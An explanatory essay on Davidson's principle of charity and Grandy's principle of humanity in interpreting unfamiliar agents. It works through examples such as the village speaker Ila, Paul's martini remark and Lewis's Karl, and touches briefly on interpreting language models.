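# The principle of charity and the principle of humanity in interpreting unfamiliar agents

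## Why does interpreting an agent require assumptions about it?

The principle of charity and the principle of humanity are rules for working out what another agent means, believes and wants. They grew out of the philosophy of language between the 1950s and the 1970s, when several philosophers asked how anyone could understand a speaker whose language nobody had yet translated. Philosophers of mind have since applied them to many kinds of agents. The rules differ in what they allow an interpreter to assume at the outset. An interpreter has to assume something because an agent's words and actions each depend on at least two things that nobody can observe directly, and any one piece of behaviour fits many combinations of them.

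When a speaker says "Es regnet" while rain falls nearby, an interpreter who knows no German may want to conclude that the sentence means that it is raining. That follows only if the speaker believes that it is raining, and the interpreter doesn't yet know what the speaker believes. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to develop the principle of charity, called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. The forces are what the words mean and what the speaker believes about the world.

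The same encyclopedia's article on *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's case of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The speaker may believe, like everyone else, that emeralds are green and use "blue" to mean green, in which case the remark is true. Or the speaker may use "blue" to mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds. Both accounts fit the remark, and an interpreter who changes the meaning can make it fit again by changing the belief.

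Actions raise the same difficulty, with desire in the place of meaning. Suppose an agent faces two closed boxes and opens box A rather than box B. On the standard model of choice, it opens the box with the higher expected value: the probability of finding what it hopes for, multiplied by how much it wants that thing. Perhaps it wants the two possible prizes equally, at 1 each, and puts the probability of success at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Then A is worth 0.8 to it and B is worth 0.2, so it opens A. But perhaps the probabilities are the other way round, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and it wants the thing it hopes to find in A ten times as much. Then A is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and B is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and it opens A again. All that the choice shows is that

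p(A) × u(A) > p(B) × u(B),

where p is the agent's probability of success with a box and u is the strength of its desire for the prize. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, any agent that wants A's prize more than four times as much as B's will open A.

An experiment could break the tie, for example by swapping the two prizes and watching whether the agent changes boxes, but only if the agent knows about the swap, which is again a claim about what it believes.

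An agent's behavior is much easier to interpret when the interpreter already knows its goals or its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and has a known utility function (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome). The point at which it switches from one treatment to the other reveals its estimates of their effects. Similarly, we can safely assume that a dog wants unattended food, and use that to infer what it believes from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts such cases with language models, where observers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

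### Can better evidence remove the need for assumptions?

Economists have studied the trade-off between belief and desire for decades, and call it the identification problem. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) adapts an example from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A neurological disease has left a man paralysed, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within the year. An economist tries to discover that figure by offering her bets, but money is worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together.

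Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. She then weighs a dollar paid on his recovery at 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a dollar paid on his continued paralysis at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The ratio is one to three, so she bets exactly like someone who thinks he has a 25% chance of recovery and values money the same either way. The economist can infer her belief from her bets only by assuming something about what money is worth to her in each case. An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), makes the same point for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, because adjusting the utilities to compensate leaves the preferences unchanged. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious and proposed to live with it "until something better comes along".

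Tsakas's solution is to tell the wife that her husband has a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug in a trial and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which of the two he took, so her bets on which he took, conditional on each outcome, are free of the distortion. Suppose these bets show that she thinks the probability he took the placebo is 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he did not. Since her overall probability for the placebo must be 50%, she must think his overall chance of recovery in the trial is 20%. It follows that she gives him a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is her original belief.

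The method replaces a poor assumption with a better one, but it still assumes that she has no stake in the drug once the outcome is known, that she revises her probabilities in a way the economist can model, and that she understands the economist's offer. An interpreter of a wholly unfamiliar agent cannot make this last assumption.

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what an agent means, believes and wants with no prior knowledge of any of the three. Davidson introduced the name in 1973. In the best-known statement of the problem, Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Davidson's interpreter has less evidence, since only behaviour is available. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) adds a version for artificial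 systems, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts, such as a neural network's weights and activations.

Facts about Karl's brain, or a network's activations, would help an interpreter, but they would not make assumptions unnecessary, because they don't by themselves show which internal states are beliefs and which are desires. Chalmers notes that a system might represent an earthquake or a war because it believes one has happened or because it has one as a goal, and these are very different things to find in an AI system. To tell them apart, an interpreter needs a principle that connects internal states with attitudes.

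The principle might simply be that the agent is consistent. Lewis and Davidson both hoped to use a theorem about Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain coherence conditions, the theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities and utilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that the preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the products of probability and utility, as in the case of the boxes, and that this leaves meaning unsettled as well as belief. They imagine an agent, Karla, who holds a sentence true when her probability for it is above about 0.5. On one assignment that fits all her preferences, she gives one sentence 0.6 and another 0.4. On another assignment that fits equally well, the figures are reversed. An interpreter who tries to make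 true whatever Karla holds true will therefore interpret her language differently depending on which assignment they use.

Savage's decision theory does yield unique probabilities, but it requires the agent to have preferences over acts that have the same consequence in every possible state of the world. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that these states include ones in which a meteorite has killed everyone. Nobody can watch Karla choose among such acts, and she may well have no preferences about them.

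Lewis came to accept that matching attitudes to behaviour would leave their content badly underdetermined. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis therefore added presumptions about which attitudes are reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life. For example, Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. If box A might hold a saucer of mud and box B a hot meal, this presumption counts heavily against the interpretation on which the agent wants the contents of A ten times as much as those of B, which no observation of the agent's choice could do.

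### Two uses of a principle of interpretation

Many of the philosophers who defend these principles think they are more than aids to discovering what an agent believes and wants. On one such view, interpretationism, having certain beliefs and desires *is* being correctly interpretable as having them. Daniel Dennett, for example, held that to really believe something is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

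The view does not attribute minds to everything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) compares a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Gravitation explains the apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts better across a range of other circumstances, so on this view the apple has no such desire. The person does have a desire for coffee, because explaining the purchase through cell biology would be far more complicated without adding enough accuracy to make up for it.

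Hattiangadi and Stefánsson count Lewis as an interpretationist, while Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, denies that he is one. Byrne means a narrower view, on which the truth about someone's attitudes necessarily matches the judgements of an ideal human interpreter. Lewis's account doesn't require such an interpreter. He writes in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that the scheme of interpretation that best satisfies the principles is "ipso facto correct", which is enough to make him an interpretationist in the broad sense.

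A principle such as charity can serve as a fallible method for discovering attitudes that the agent has anyway, or as part of an account of what having those attitudes consists in. The two uses are easily confused, because even philosophers who care only about the account often describe an interpreter at work. Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl, his imagined agent, determine the mental ones, and he warned that this was not "any real-life task" of finding out about Karl. Nobody could ever collect all the physical facts about Karl, which would be a serious objection to a proposed method but is no objection to Lewis.

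A subtler example concerns the decision theorists' theorems. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that these show only that an agent *can be represented* as having certain degrees of belief, not that the agent has them. This objection seems to me decisive against anyone who uses the theorems purely to discover an agent's degrees of belief, unless they can give a further reason to trust the representation. But as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe, an interpretationist rejects the distinction, holding that to have the attitudes is to be representable in the right way.

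An objection can also count against a claim about what it is to have beliefs without counting much against a method of interpretation. Hardly anyone's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. If satisfying them were part of having beliefs, most people would have none, which is absurd. This is much less of a problem for an interpreter who uses the axioms as a rough model of human choice, because a rough model can be useful even when it is false in detail. Byrne discusses another example, from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls every movement of a brainless human body so that it behaves just like a person. If the body has no beliefs, as Peacocke thinks, then behaving like a believer is not sufficient for being one, but interpreters who only want to understand their neighbours need not change their method.

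A tie for best interpretation also means something different in each use. For someone using charity as a method, it means that the evidence has run out and that one of the interpretations may still be right. For Lewis, it means that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the interpretations conflict, although he thought a drastic conflict would show only that philosophers had not yet found all the principles.

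### Wilson and Quine

The philosopher Neil Wilson coined the term "principle of charity" in 1959 for the rule that a name should be taken to refer to whatever makes as many of the speaker's statements as possible true. Suppose someone tells you that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, married Anne Hathaway, died in 1616 and was stabbed to death in Deptford. Under Wilson's rule, you would take "Marlowe" to mean Shakespeare, because the first three claims are true of him and only the stabbing is true of Christopher Marlowe.

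W. V. Quine applied the idea much more widely in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating an entirely unknown language using only what its speakers do and what is happening around them. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She can test this translation against many others by asking "Gavagai?" on later occasions and noting when the speaker assents. But she can't test it this way against "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. She will still choose "rabbit", because she treats the speaker as someone who thinks much as she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine also held that if a translation makes speakers say too many silly things, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the speakers.

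The argument compares how likely a speaker is to say something absurd with how likely a translator is to make a mistake. It is a good argument for human beings, because we know roughly how often people say absurd things and we know that translators make mistakes. It is weaker for an agent of a kind nobody has interpreted before, because we have no idea how much silliness to expect. Quine held that there was no fact about which translation was correct, so he did not think that good practical reasons for preferring "rabbit" made it the one correct translation. Davidson took up the rule and gave it a much larger role.

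Under the principle of charity, in the form that descends from Davidson, one should interpret an agent so that its beliefs come out largely true and coherent by the interpreter's own standards. Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Under this principle, one should interpret an agent so that the relations among its beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar to ours as possible.

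## What does Davidson's principle of charity require?

Davidson said he took the principle of charity from Quine and widened it. In *Context as Relevance-Driven Abduction and Charitable Satisficing*, Attardo (2016) reports Davidson's view that Quine applied charity only to logical words such as "not" and "and", while Davidson himself applied it to everything a speaker accepts.

An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what her sentences mean, and vice versa. Charity breaks this circle by having the interpreter assume that the speaker is usually right. The circumstances in which she accepts a sentence are then a good guide to when it is true, which is in turn a good guide to what it means.

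### Building a theory from a few utterances

Davidson's interpreter starts from a single attitude, holding a sentence true, because it is often possible to tell that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what the sentence means. The aim is to construct a theory of truth for the speaker's language, of the kind that the logician Alfred Tarski devised for formal languages. For every sentence of the language, the theory should entail a statement of the form

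s is true if and only if p,

where s names the speaker's sentence and p is a sentence of the interpreter's own language. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Since "Es regnet" is true on some days and false on others, the statement also has to mention the speaker and the time. Roberts (2018), in *Does Meaning Evolve?*, points out that this reverses the usual order, in which we have to know what a sentence means before we can find out whether it is true.

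Suppose an interpreter spends some days in a village with a small boy, a dog and a speaker named Ila. The interpreter tries out sentences she has overheard and notes when Ila accepts them.

| Sentence | Ila accepts it when | Ila rejects it when |
|---|---|---|
| Mika sevo | the dog is asleep | the dog is awake |
| Mika tanu | the dog is eating | the dog is not eating |
| Rul sevo | the boy is asleep | the boy is awake |
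| ne Mika sevo | the dog is awake | the dog is asleep |
| Mika rohu | always | never |

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson has the interpreter look for logical structure first. Ila accepts "ne Mika sevo" exactly when she rejects "Mika sevo", so "ne" probably means "not". This inference already assumes that Ila doesn't generally accept contradictions.

The interpreter next turns to sentences that Ila accepts at some times and rejects at others. Ila accepts "Mika sevo" when the dog is asleep. The interpreter assumes that Ila is right and concludes that the sentence is true when the dog is asleep. She can now write down a small theory: "Mika" refers to the dog, "Rul" refers to the boy, "sevo" is true of whatever is asleep, "tanu" is true of whatever is eating, and a name followed by one of these words makes a true sentence if the word is true of the thing named. It follows that "Rul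 tanu" is true if and only if the boy is eating. The interpreter has never heard this sentence, but she can try it on Ila when the boy is eating. If Ila rejects it, the theory needs revision. Perhaps "tanu" applies only to animals, like the German verb "fressen".

The interpreter leaves sentences like "Mika rohu" for last. Ila accepts this one whatever is going on around her, so it could mean that the dog is old, that the dog is hers, or that the dog was once her grandmother. The interpreter must first understand other sentences that contain "rohu", or the reasons Ila gives for this one.

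### From maximising agreement to optimising it

One morning Ila looks into the boy's hut and accepts "Rul sevo", but Rul has heaped his blanket over a basket and gone fishing. On the theory so far, Ila is mistaken. The interpreter could avoid attributing this mistake to her by deciding that "sevo" is true of anyone who is asleep *or* who has left a heaped-up blanket where he sleeps. Everything Ila has accepted would then be true. An interpreter who simply maximised the number of true beliefs would have to prefer this absurd theory.

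In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson conceded that a theory for a single speaker would have many equally good rivals, as with the speaker who calls emeralds "blue". Far fewer rivals remain for a community that seems to share a language, because one theory must fit every speaker.

Suppose that Teb, who can see both the blanket and the river, rejects "Rul sevo". Ila is wrong if "sevo" means "asleep", and Teb is wrong if it has the odd meaning. Each theory leaves exactly one error, so the interpreter can't choose between them by counting errors. But Ila's error is easy to understand, because she couldn't see the river. On the odd theory, Teb has failed to apply a common word of his own language to a blanket in plain view, and nothing explains why, so the interpreter should stick with "asleep".

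Davidson's own formulations moved in this direction. In the 1973 paper he still describes the goal as maximising agreement, but he warns against taking the phrase literally, because a language contains infinitely many sentences and because it makes sense to allow for intelligible mistakes once a theory begins to take shape. In a later essay, which Attardo quotes, he wrote that "a better word might be optimize". In the introduction to *Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (1984), he insisted that the aim of interpretation is understanding, and that agreement matters only because understanding requires agreement of the right sort.

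These changes make the principle much more plausible but also much less definite. Unlike the rule "maximise the number of true beliefs", "optimise agreement" requires ranking errors from the forgivable to the bizarre, and Davidson offered no formula for doing so. Grandy made explicable errors like Ila's central to the principle of humanity.

### Coherence and correspondence

In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson divided charity into two principles. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to "discover a degree of logical consistency in the thought of the speaker" (quoted in *Situated psychology as triangulated*). The principle of correspondence requires her to assume that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. The interpreter in the village relied on coherence when she took "ne" to mean "not",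 and on correspondence when she took "sevo" to mean "asleep".

A decision can be coherent even when it rests on a false belief. Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, discuss a court case about a woman who refused a medically necessary hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed that she had none. Her refusal followed from what she believed and wanted, but she had two grown-up children. The court allowed the hospital to override her. Everyone involved could still identify her mistake, but only because they took her to be right about a great deal else, including what children are and what the operation would do. Banner and Szmukler take this to be Davidson's general point that error stands out only against a broad background of true and coherent beliefs.

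An interpreter learns very little from coherence alone. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, describes a football supporter who estimates a team's chance of scoring with its next shot by dividing its goals so far by its shots so far. After two misses, the supporter is certain that the third shot will miss too, which is silly but breaks no law of probability.

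Consistency doesn't determine what words refer to either. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) develop a method, partly inspired by Davidson, in which a computer tests a translation of an argument into logic by checking whether the whole argument comes out valid. In their example, a speaker assumes that all fish live in water and says "Nemo lives in the bucket". A theory that contains this sentence but omits the rule about fish remains consistent even if Nemo is a fish and "the bucket" refers to a waterless cage. Adding the rule would exclude that reading, but only if we already know that "fish" and "water" mean fish and water.

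Davidson's later writings therefore put more and more weight on the surroundings. Sumpter treats this as a third constraint alongside coherence and charity, and uses Davidson's term for it, triangulation. What a person's beliefs are about depends on that person, the other people who have to understand them, and the world they all share. In the village, the dog fixes what "Mika" refers to because Ila and the interpreter both react to it and can see each other reacting.

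Davidson allowed for a good deal of incoherence in the people being interpreted, as long as it was the exception. Oaksford (2014), in *Normativity, interpretation, and Bayesian models*, uses experiments on argument to defend the assumption that other people share our standards of reasoning. The experimenters told participants how strongly one person believed a conclusion, showed them another person's argument for it, and asked how convinced the first person ought to be. The answers closely matched the predictions of probability theory. This is good evidence that people *judge* one another by roughly these standards, but it is weaker evidence that people live up to them and no evidence about agents other than human beings. Oaksford mentions several well-known ways in which people fall short, such as the tendency to rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts.

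Davidson did not think this left the interpreter free to try some other assumption. If we can't interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our own standards, he wrote in 1973, then we have no reason to regard it as rational, or to think that it believes or says anything. Having no reason to count a creature as a believer is different from having a reason to count it as a non-believer, so a very unfamiliar agent may have beliefs that an interpreter has failed to find. But if interpretationism is right, an agent that no charitable interpreter could ever make sense of has no beliefs.

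### Could most of an agent's beliefs be false?

Davidson drew a much bolder conclusion from the same considerations: "Massive error about the world is simply unintelligible" (quoted in Attardo). He argued that a belief gets its subject matter from the beliefs that surround it.

Suppose a woman tells us that whales are fish. We take her to have a false belief about whales because she also believes that they are very large, live in the sea and come up to breathe. Now suppose we replace these other beliefs one at a time, so that she thinks whales are small, have feathers, nest in trees and sing at dawn. Long before the end of the list, we would stop thinking that she was mistaken about whales and decide that "whale" was her word for a bird. On that interpretation, nearly everything she says is true. Someone who seems to be wrong about almost everything to do with whales is therefore not talking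 about whales at all.

The argument is persuasive about whales, but it is hard to say how far it extends. Davidson took it far enough to question whether some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. "*This* earth?" he asked. Our earth is a planet that orbits the sun, and he doubted that people who believed nothing of the kind could have been thinking about it.

Attardo replies that the ancients could have been wrong about a few thousand things and right about millions of others, such as that the earth exists and that it is too big to cross on foot in several days. He also grades introductory linguistics exams, and has no difficulty believing that people can be massively wrong about linguistics. But the students who make these errors must still know that the subject exists, that they are taking an exam in it and that it is better to pass. The argument therefore seems best understood as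 allowing that error about a whole science or cosmology is intelligible if the people who make it are right about enough ordinary things.

"Enough" is vague here because nobody knows how to count beliefs. As Chalmers notes, someone who believes that p arguably also believes that p or q, for any q. If so, the woman who thinks that whales are fish has infinitely many true beliefs that follow from her mistake, such as that whales are fish or snow is white, and that whales are fish or Paris is in France. She also has infinitely many false ones, such as that whales are fish and snow is white. Neither total is larger in any useful sense, so the claim that "most" of her beliefs are true has no clear meaning until somebody says which beliefs count and for how much. Attardo's thousands and millions have the same problem. His reply needs a claim about *kinds* of belief, that a person has to be right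 about some familiar and basic matters in order to be wrong about anything more remote.

Another objection is that a belief can be about something even if the believer has few true beliefs about it. According to Attardo, the philosopher Colin McGinn accepts that an interpreter must find speakers consistent and rational but denies that she must find their beliefs true. Suppose the woman is now on a boat, looking at an actual whale. Like the sailors in some medieval legends, she takes it for an island. She believes that it is made of rock, that it has been there for centuries and that it would be a good place to light a fire. These beliefs are all false, but they are plainly about the whale, because she is looking at it.

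Davidson could answer that she is still right that something is in front of her, that it is dark, and that it rises above the water. His principle of correspondence, which emphasizes what a speaker is responding to, fits the case fairly well. But he would be conceding a lot, because if a few perceptual beliefs can connect a person's thoughts to the world, nearly everything else the person believes could be false.

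Agreement also does not guarantee truth. Charity requires the interpreter to find the speaker right by the interpreter's own standards. If the interpreter on the boat also thinks that the whale is an island, she will find that they agree, but both will be wrong. Attardo observes that Davidson seems to waver between the two claims, sometimes speaking of beliefs that are true by our own standards and sometimes of beliefs that are simply true.

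Davidson tried to close the gap between agreement and truth by imagining an omniscient interpreter who interprets us as we interpret each other. To make sense of us, this interpreter would have to find that we largely agreed with it. Since all its beliefs are true, most of ours would have to be true as well.

Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument doesn't work as it stands. At most it shows that *if* an omniscient interpreter existed, it would find most of our beliefs true. To conclude that most of our beliefs are actually true, we would need to know that our beliefs and surroundings would be the same whether or not the interpreter existed. Even if we are victims of some enormous deception, we might not be deceived in the circumstances where an omniscient interpreter exists.

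It is also unclear why an omniscient interpreter would use charity. It would know that Ila could not see the river, so it could attribute a false belief to her. If we had all spent our lives in Ila's position, it could attribute false beliefs to all of us. A being that knows everything also already knows what we believe, so it has no need to interpret us.

A defender of Davidson can still argue that a belief is about whatever normally causes it. On this view, someone who had received nothing but electrical signals from a computer since birth would have beliefs about the computer, many of them true, rather than false beliefs about trees and houses. This may be correct, but it is a theory about causes and content, and the omniscient interpreter adds nothing to it. Some readers had taken the story of the radical interpreter as a direct argument against the possibility of massive error, but in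 "Radical Interpretation Interpreted" (1994) Davidson seems to reject that reading.

An interpreter who uses charity only as a method does not need the bold conclusion. She has to start from her own view of the world because she has no other, and she can correct her interpretations if that view turns out to be wrong.

### Adding desires

The procedure in the village covers belief and meaning but not what Ila wants. Davidson added desire in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning and Action" (1980). The interpreter now starts from a different attitude, the speaker's preference that one sentence be true rather than another. As Oaksford explains, she has to work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together from these preferences.

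Davidson used Jeffrey's decision theory, which *Counterfactual Desirability* states formally. In this theory, every proposition except the impossible one has both a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is roughly how welcome the news that it was true would be. A trivial truth such as "either it will rain or it won't" is not news, so we can set its desirability at 0.

Jeffrey's theory applies to propositions, whose content is already settled, but the interpreter has only sentences that she can't yet understand. Davidson therefore began by looking for logical words in the pattern of preferences. If the truth of a sentence would be good news for Ila, the truth of its negation must be bad news, because the two possibilities have to average out at 0. So a word that reliably turns good news into bad, and vice versa, is a candidate for "not". Davidson worked with the single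 connective "not both", which can be used to define all the others.

Suppose, then, that the interpreter has identified "ne" in this way and is studying a sentence X. By comparing X with many other sentences, she estimates its desirability for Ila at 3 and the desirability of "ne X" at −1. The only probability for X that makes the average come out at 0 is one quarter:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.

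Ila would be delighted to learn that X is true and only slightly disappointed to learn that it is false, because she already expects it to be false. The interpreter has found out how strongly Ila believes X without knowing what X means.

Now suppose that whenever dark clouds gather, the figures change to 1 and −3. By the same calculation, Ila's probability for X has risen to three quarters. The interpreter assumes that Ila reacts to clouds much as she herself would, and guesses that X means "It will rain" and that Ila wants rain. The interpreter still relies on correspondence to connect the sentence with the weather, but she can now do so for degrees of belief, and the same calculation also gives her Ila's desires.

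The calculation assumes the numbers 3 and −1, which an interpreter can't observe. She can observe which of two sentences Ila would rather have true. But as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson objected, preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the products of probability and desirability. Here the products are 0.75 for X and −0.75 for "ne X". A probability of one half for X, with desirabilities of 1.5 and −1.5, gives the same products. As long as no news could be worse for Ila than −3 on the original scale, the interpreter can adjust the figures for every other sentence to match without changing any of Ila's preferences. Her preferences would settle the probabilities only if there were no limit to how good or how bad news could be for her.

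Even if an interpreter could assign an agent unique probabilities, the agent's choices would not settle the overall level of his desires. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, compares two men whose desires follow the same pattern at very different levels. Bob hates almost everything, but hates running a little less than watching television, while Bob* loves almost everything, and loves running a little more than watching television. Their lives have been as similar as this difference allows, and they have the same beliefs about their options. Both go running, and Williams thinks that they could make the same choice in every situation. Adding a constant to all of Bob's desires turns him into Bob*, so an interpreter cannot tell from either man's choices which of them she is dealing with. If there is a fact about which man wants to run more, it must depend on something besides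 their choices. Williams suggests that it depends partly on how pleasant or unpleasant they find things, and partly on standards for how strongly it is reasonable to want those things.

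## What does Grandy's principle of humanity change?

An interpreter who follows Richard Grandy's principle of humanity cares less about whether Ila was right about the sleeping boy than about being able to understand why she thought he was there.

Grandy was responding to Quine rather than Davidson. He took Quine to mean that translators should maximise their agreement with speakers about obvious truths. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, explains that Grandy accepted this but thought Quine had neglected two facts about obviousness. It comes in degrees, so agreement should count for more when the matter is more obvious. It also depends on the speaker's situation, including her attention, expectations, instruments and past experiences. For example, a sailor with a telescope can see that a distant ship is flying a yellow flag, while the sailor next to her,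 who has no telescope, can deny it without being silly.

### Using ourselves as a model

Grandy's argument in *Reference, meaning, and belief* starts from the purpose of translation. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) explains that Grandy thought we translate people mainly to predict what they will do. A translation of someone's words helps us work out their beliefs and desires, but these yield a prediction only when we add an account of how they lead to action. Decision theory is one such account. Grandy objected that we don't use it in practice, apparently because we would need to know the person's whole system of attitudes. Instead, we imagine having some of the other person's beliefs and desires, and ask how we would act.

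This works only if the other person's attitudes are related to one another roughly as ours are. Siantonas imagines two translations of what a bridegroom has said. On one, he wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy. We know what it is like to be torn in this way, and we can predict that he will dance. On the other, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal. We can't predict anything from that, because we can't tell whether he wants Leeds to win.

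Grandy concluded that a translator should make "the imputed pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" as much like our own as possible. These relations include how surroundings lead to beliefs (someone standing in the rain usually believes it is raining), how some beliefs lead to others, and how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The principle doesn't require that the beliefs be true or that we share them.

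Grandy's argument gives us a good reason to hope that other agents resemble us, but a weaker reason to think that they do. If the bridegroom really does want to dance with an abacus, the more sensible translation will lead us to a confident but wrong prediction. And when we have a better model than ourselves, by Grandy's reasoning we should use it. A beekeeper predicts a swarm from what she knows about bees, and would do badly if she asked herself what she would do in a hive. In *Charity Goes Deep*, Avramides (2025) takes the lesson of Davidson's work to be that charity is not optional. Grandy's argument can't establish anything so strong for the principle of humanity, because it applies only to interpreters who want predictions and have nothing better than themselves to base them on. Most of us are in that position most of the time when we deal with other people.

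### The philosopher in the garden

In Grandy's main example, a guest named Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." In Siantonas's account, Paul is looking at a man who is drinking a martini but is not a philosopher. Another man, out of sight in the garden, is also drinking a martini, and he is a philosopher.

An interpreter who wants to make as many of Paul's remarks true as possible will take him to be talking about the man in the garden. This is clearly wrong, because Paul didn't know that man was there, and in Paul's place we would have no beliefs about him. But we might easily mistake the man in front of us for a philosopher, perhaps because of his beard. Grandy concludes, in a line Gibson quotes, that it is "better to attribute to him an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". More generally, an explicable error is a false belief or faulty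 inference that the agent's situation and history make understandable.

The verdict stays the same if the man in view has only water in his martini glass. Paul is then wrong about both the drink and the man's profession if he means the man in view, but he still makes no error if he means the man in the garden. Someone who counts errors should now be even surer that Paul means the man in the garden. But both errors are easy to explain, since nobody can tell water from gin across a room.

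The principle of humanity can also favour an interpretation on which Paul is right. Suppose the host had telephoned Paul that afternoon to say that one of the guests, a philosopher, would be out in the garden all evening with a martini. Someone at the door now asks Paul whether he knows anything about the other guests, and he gives the same answer in the same words. He is now talking about the man in the garden, and what he says is true. The party is exactly the same in both cases, so the interpretation changes only because Paul's past is different.

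Grandy explained such differences with what he called a causal theory of belief. Roughly, people form beliefs about a physical object only if they have had some causal contact with it, however indirect, and the telephone call would count. Gibson tells a variant of the story in which we can also see what caused the mistake. Paul says "John is a philosopher" because he has misheard the name of a man called Ron, whom someone described as a philatelist. A philosopher called John happens to be in the garden.

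These examples refute the rule of simply counting truths, but they may not refute Quine, since Siantonas and Gibson both doubt that he held such a rule.

### Resembling us and making sense to us

Similarity to our own pattern can mean two things. On the similarity reading, we should attribute to an agent the attitudes we would have if we were now in its surroundings. On the intelligibility reading, we should attribute attitudes that we can understand the agent having, given everything that has happened to it. Both readings give the same interpretation of Paul's original remark, because most of us have been new arrivals at a party.

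The similarity and intelligibility readings support different attributions when an agent's history is very different from ours. Many people feel uneasy on a glass floor high above a street, even though they believe it will hold. We should attribute the same unease to a pigeon walking across the floor on the similarity reading, but not on the intelligibility reading, because a pigeon has spent its life stepping off ledges without harm.

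The difference can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose a fisherman hears a boy whistle and immediately takes in his sails. Few of us believe that whistling causes storms, so on the similarity reading we should hesitate to attribute that belief to the fisherman. But the belief is intelligible once we learn that everyone who taught him to sail held it.

A defender of the similarity reading can reply that the fisherman does resemble us, because we too believe most of what our teachers told us. This is fair, but the defender is then no longer comparing present surroundings and present beliefs. We and the fisherman share a way of forming beliefs from our whole histories, which the intelligibility reading already relied on.

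### Lewis on evidence and training

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* gives the most detailed version of the intelligibility reading. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, the paper began as a response to Davidson. Lewis doesn't cite Grandy and calls his principle charity, so the names "charity" and "humanity" don't reliably show who holds which view.

Lewis starts with a crude version of charity, on which Karl shares our beliefs and desires as far as the other constraints allow. He objects that Karl's "life history of evidence and training" may have led Karl into understandable error. We shouldn't credit Karl with our beliefs if he has had no reason to share them, and we should credit him with the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training.

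The improved version of the principle replaces shared beliefs with a shared way of forming them. There must be some inductive method M, which takes a body of evidence and returns a set of beliefs, such that

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs.

There must also be a common system V of basic values, covering what we and Karl want for its own sake, such that

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and

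V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires.

For example, suppose M is Laplace's rule of succession, under which someone who has seen n swans, k of them white, assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next swan being white. We have seen 98 swans, 48 of them white, so our probability is 49%. Karl grew up beside a lake where he saw 18 swans, all of them white, so the same rule gives him 95%. On the crude version, we should attribute our own 49% to Karl, whereas on the improved version we should attribute 95% to him, although we think this figure is much too high.

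Desires work similarly. If Karl has a cough and has heard that raw eel cures coughs, he may want raw eel when we do not, even though we all want to be healthy.

Lewis stressed the word "approximately" because training can also change the method and the values themselves. If Karl never learned to beware of hasty generalisation, seeing 18 white swans may make him certain that the next one will be white. Or he may simply like raw eel because he grew up eating it. We can't tell from common sense exactly how upbringing has these effects, so Lewis suggests that we leave them out of the principle and avoid applying it too strictly.

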